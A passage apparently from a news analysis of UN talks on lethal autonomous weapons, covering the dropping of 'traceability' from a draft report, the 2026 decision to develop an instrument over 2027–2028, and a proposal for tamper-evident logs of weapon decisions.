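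The report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained when he presented it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Losing the word "traceability" from a non-binding text is a limited setback, and the word could return in a later draft. Still, three years of talks had produced wide support for the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but no agreement on the records that would help apply it.

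On 21 November 2026, the convention's parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The legal news site Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

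Utrecht's sentence would be a natural starting point for a rule on logs, but as proposed it would let each state keep its own records for as long as it liked, in a form it could rewrite. To help outsiders, the rule would have to set a minimum retention period, require tamper evidence and have someone outside the state hold the hashes. It would also have to cover semi-autonomous weapons. The UN group's definition leaves out drones like the one that hit the truck, because an operator selected the target.
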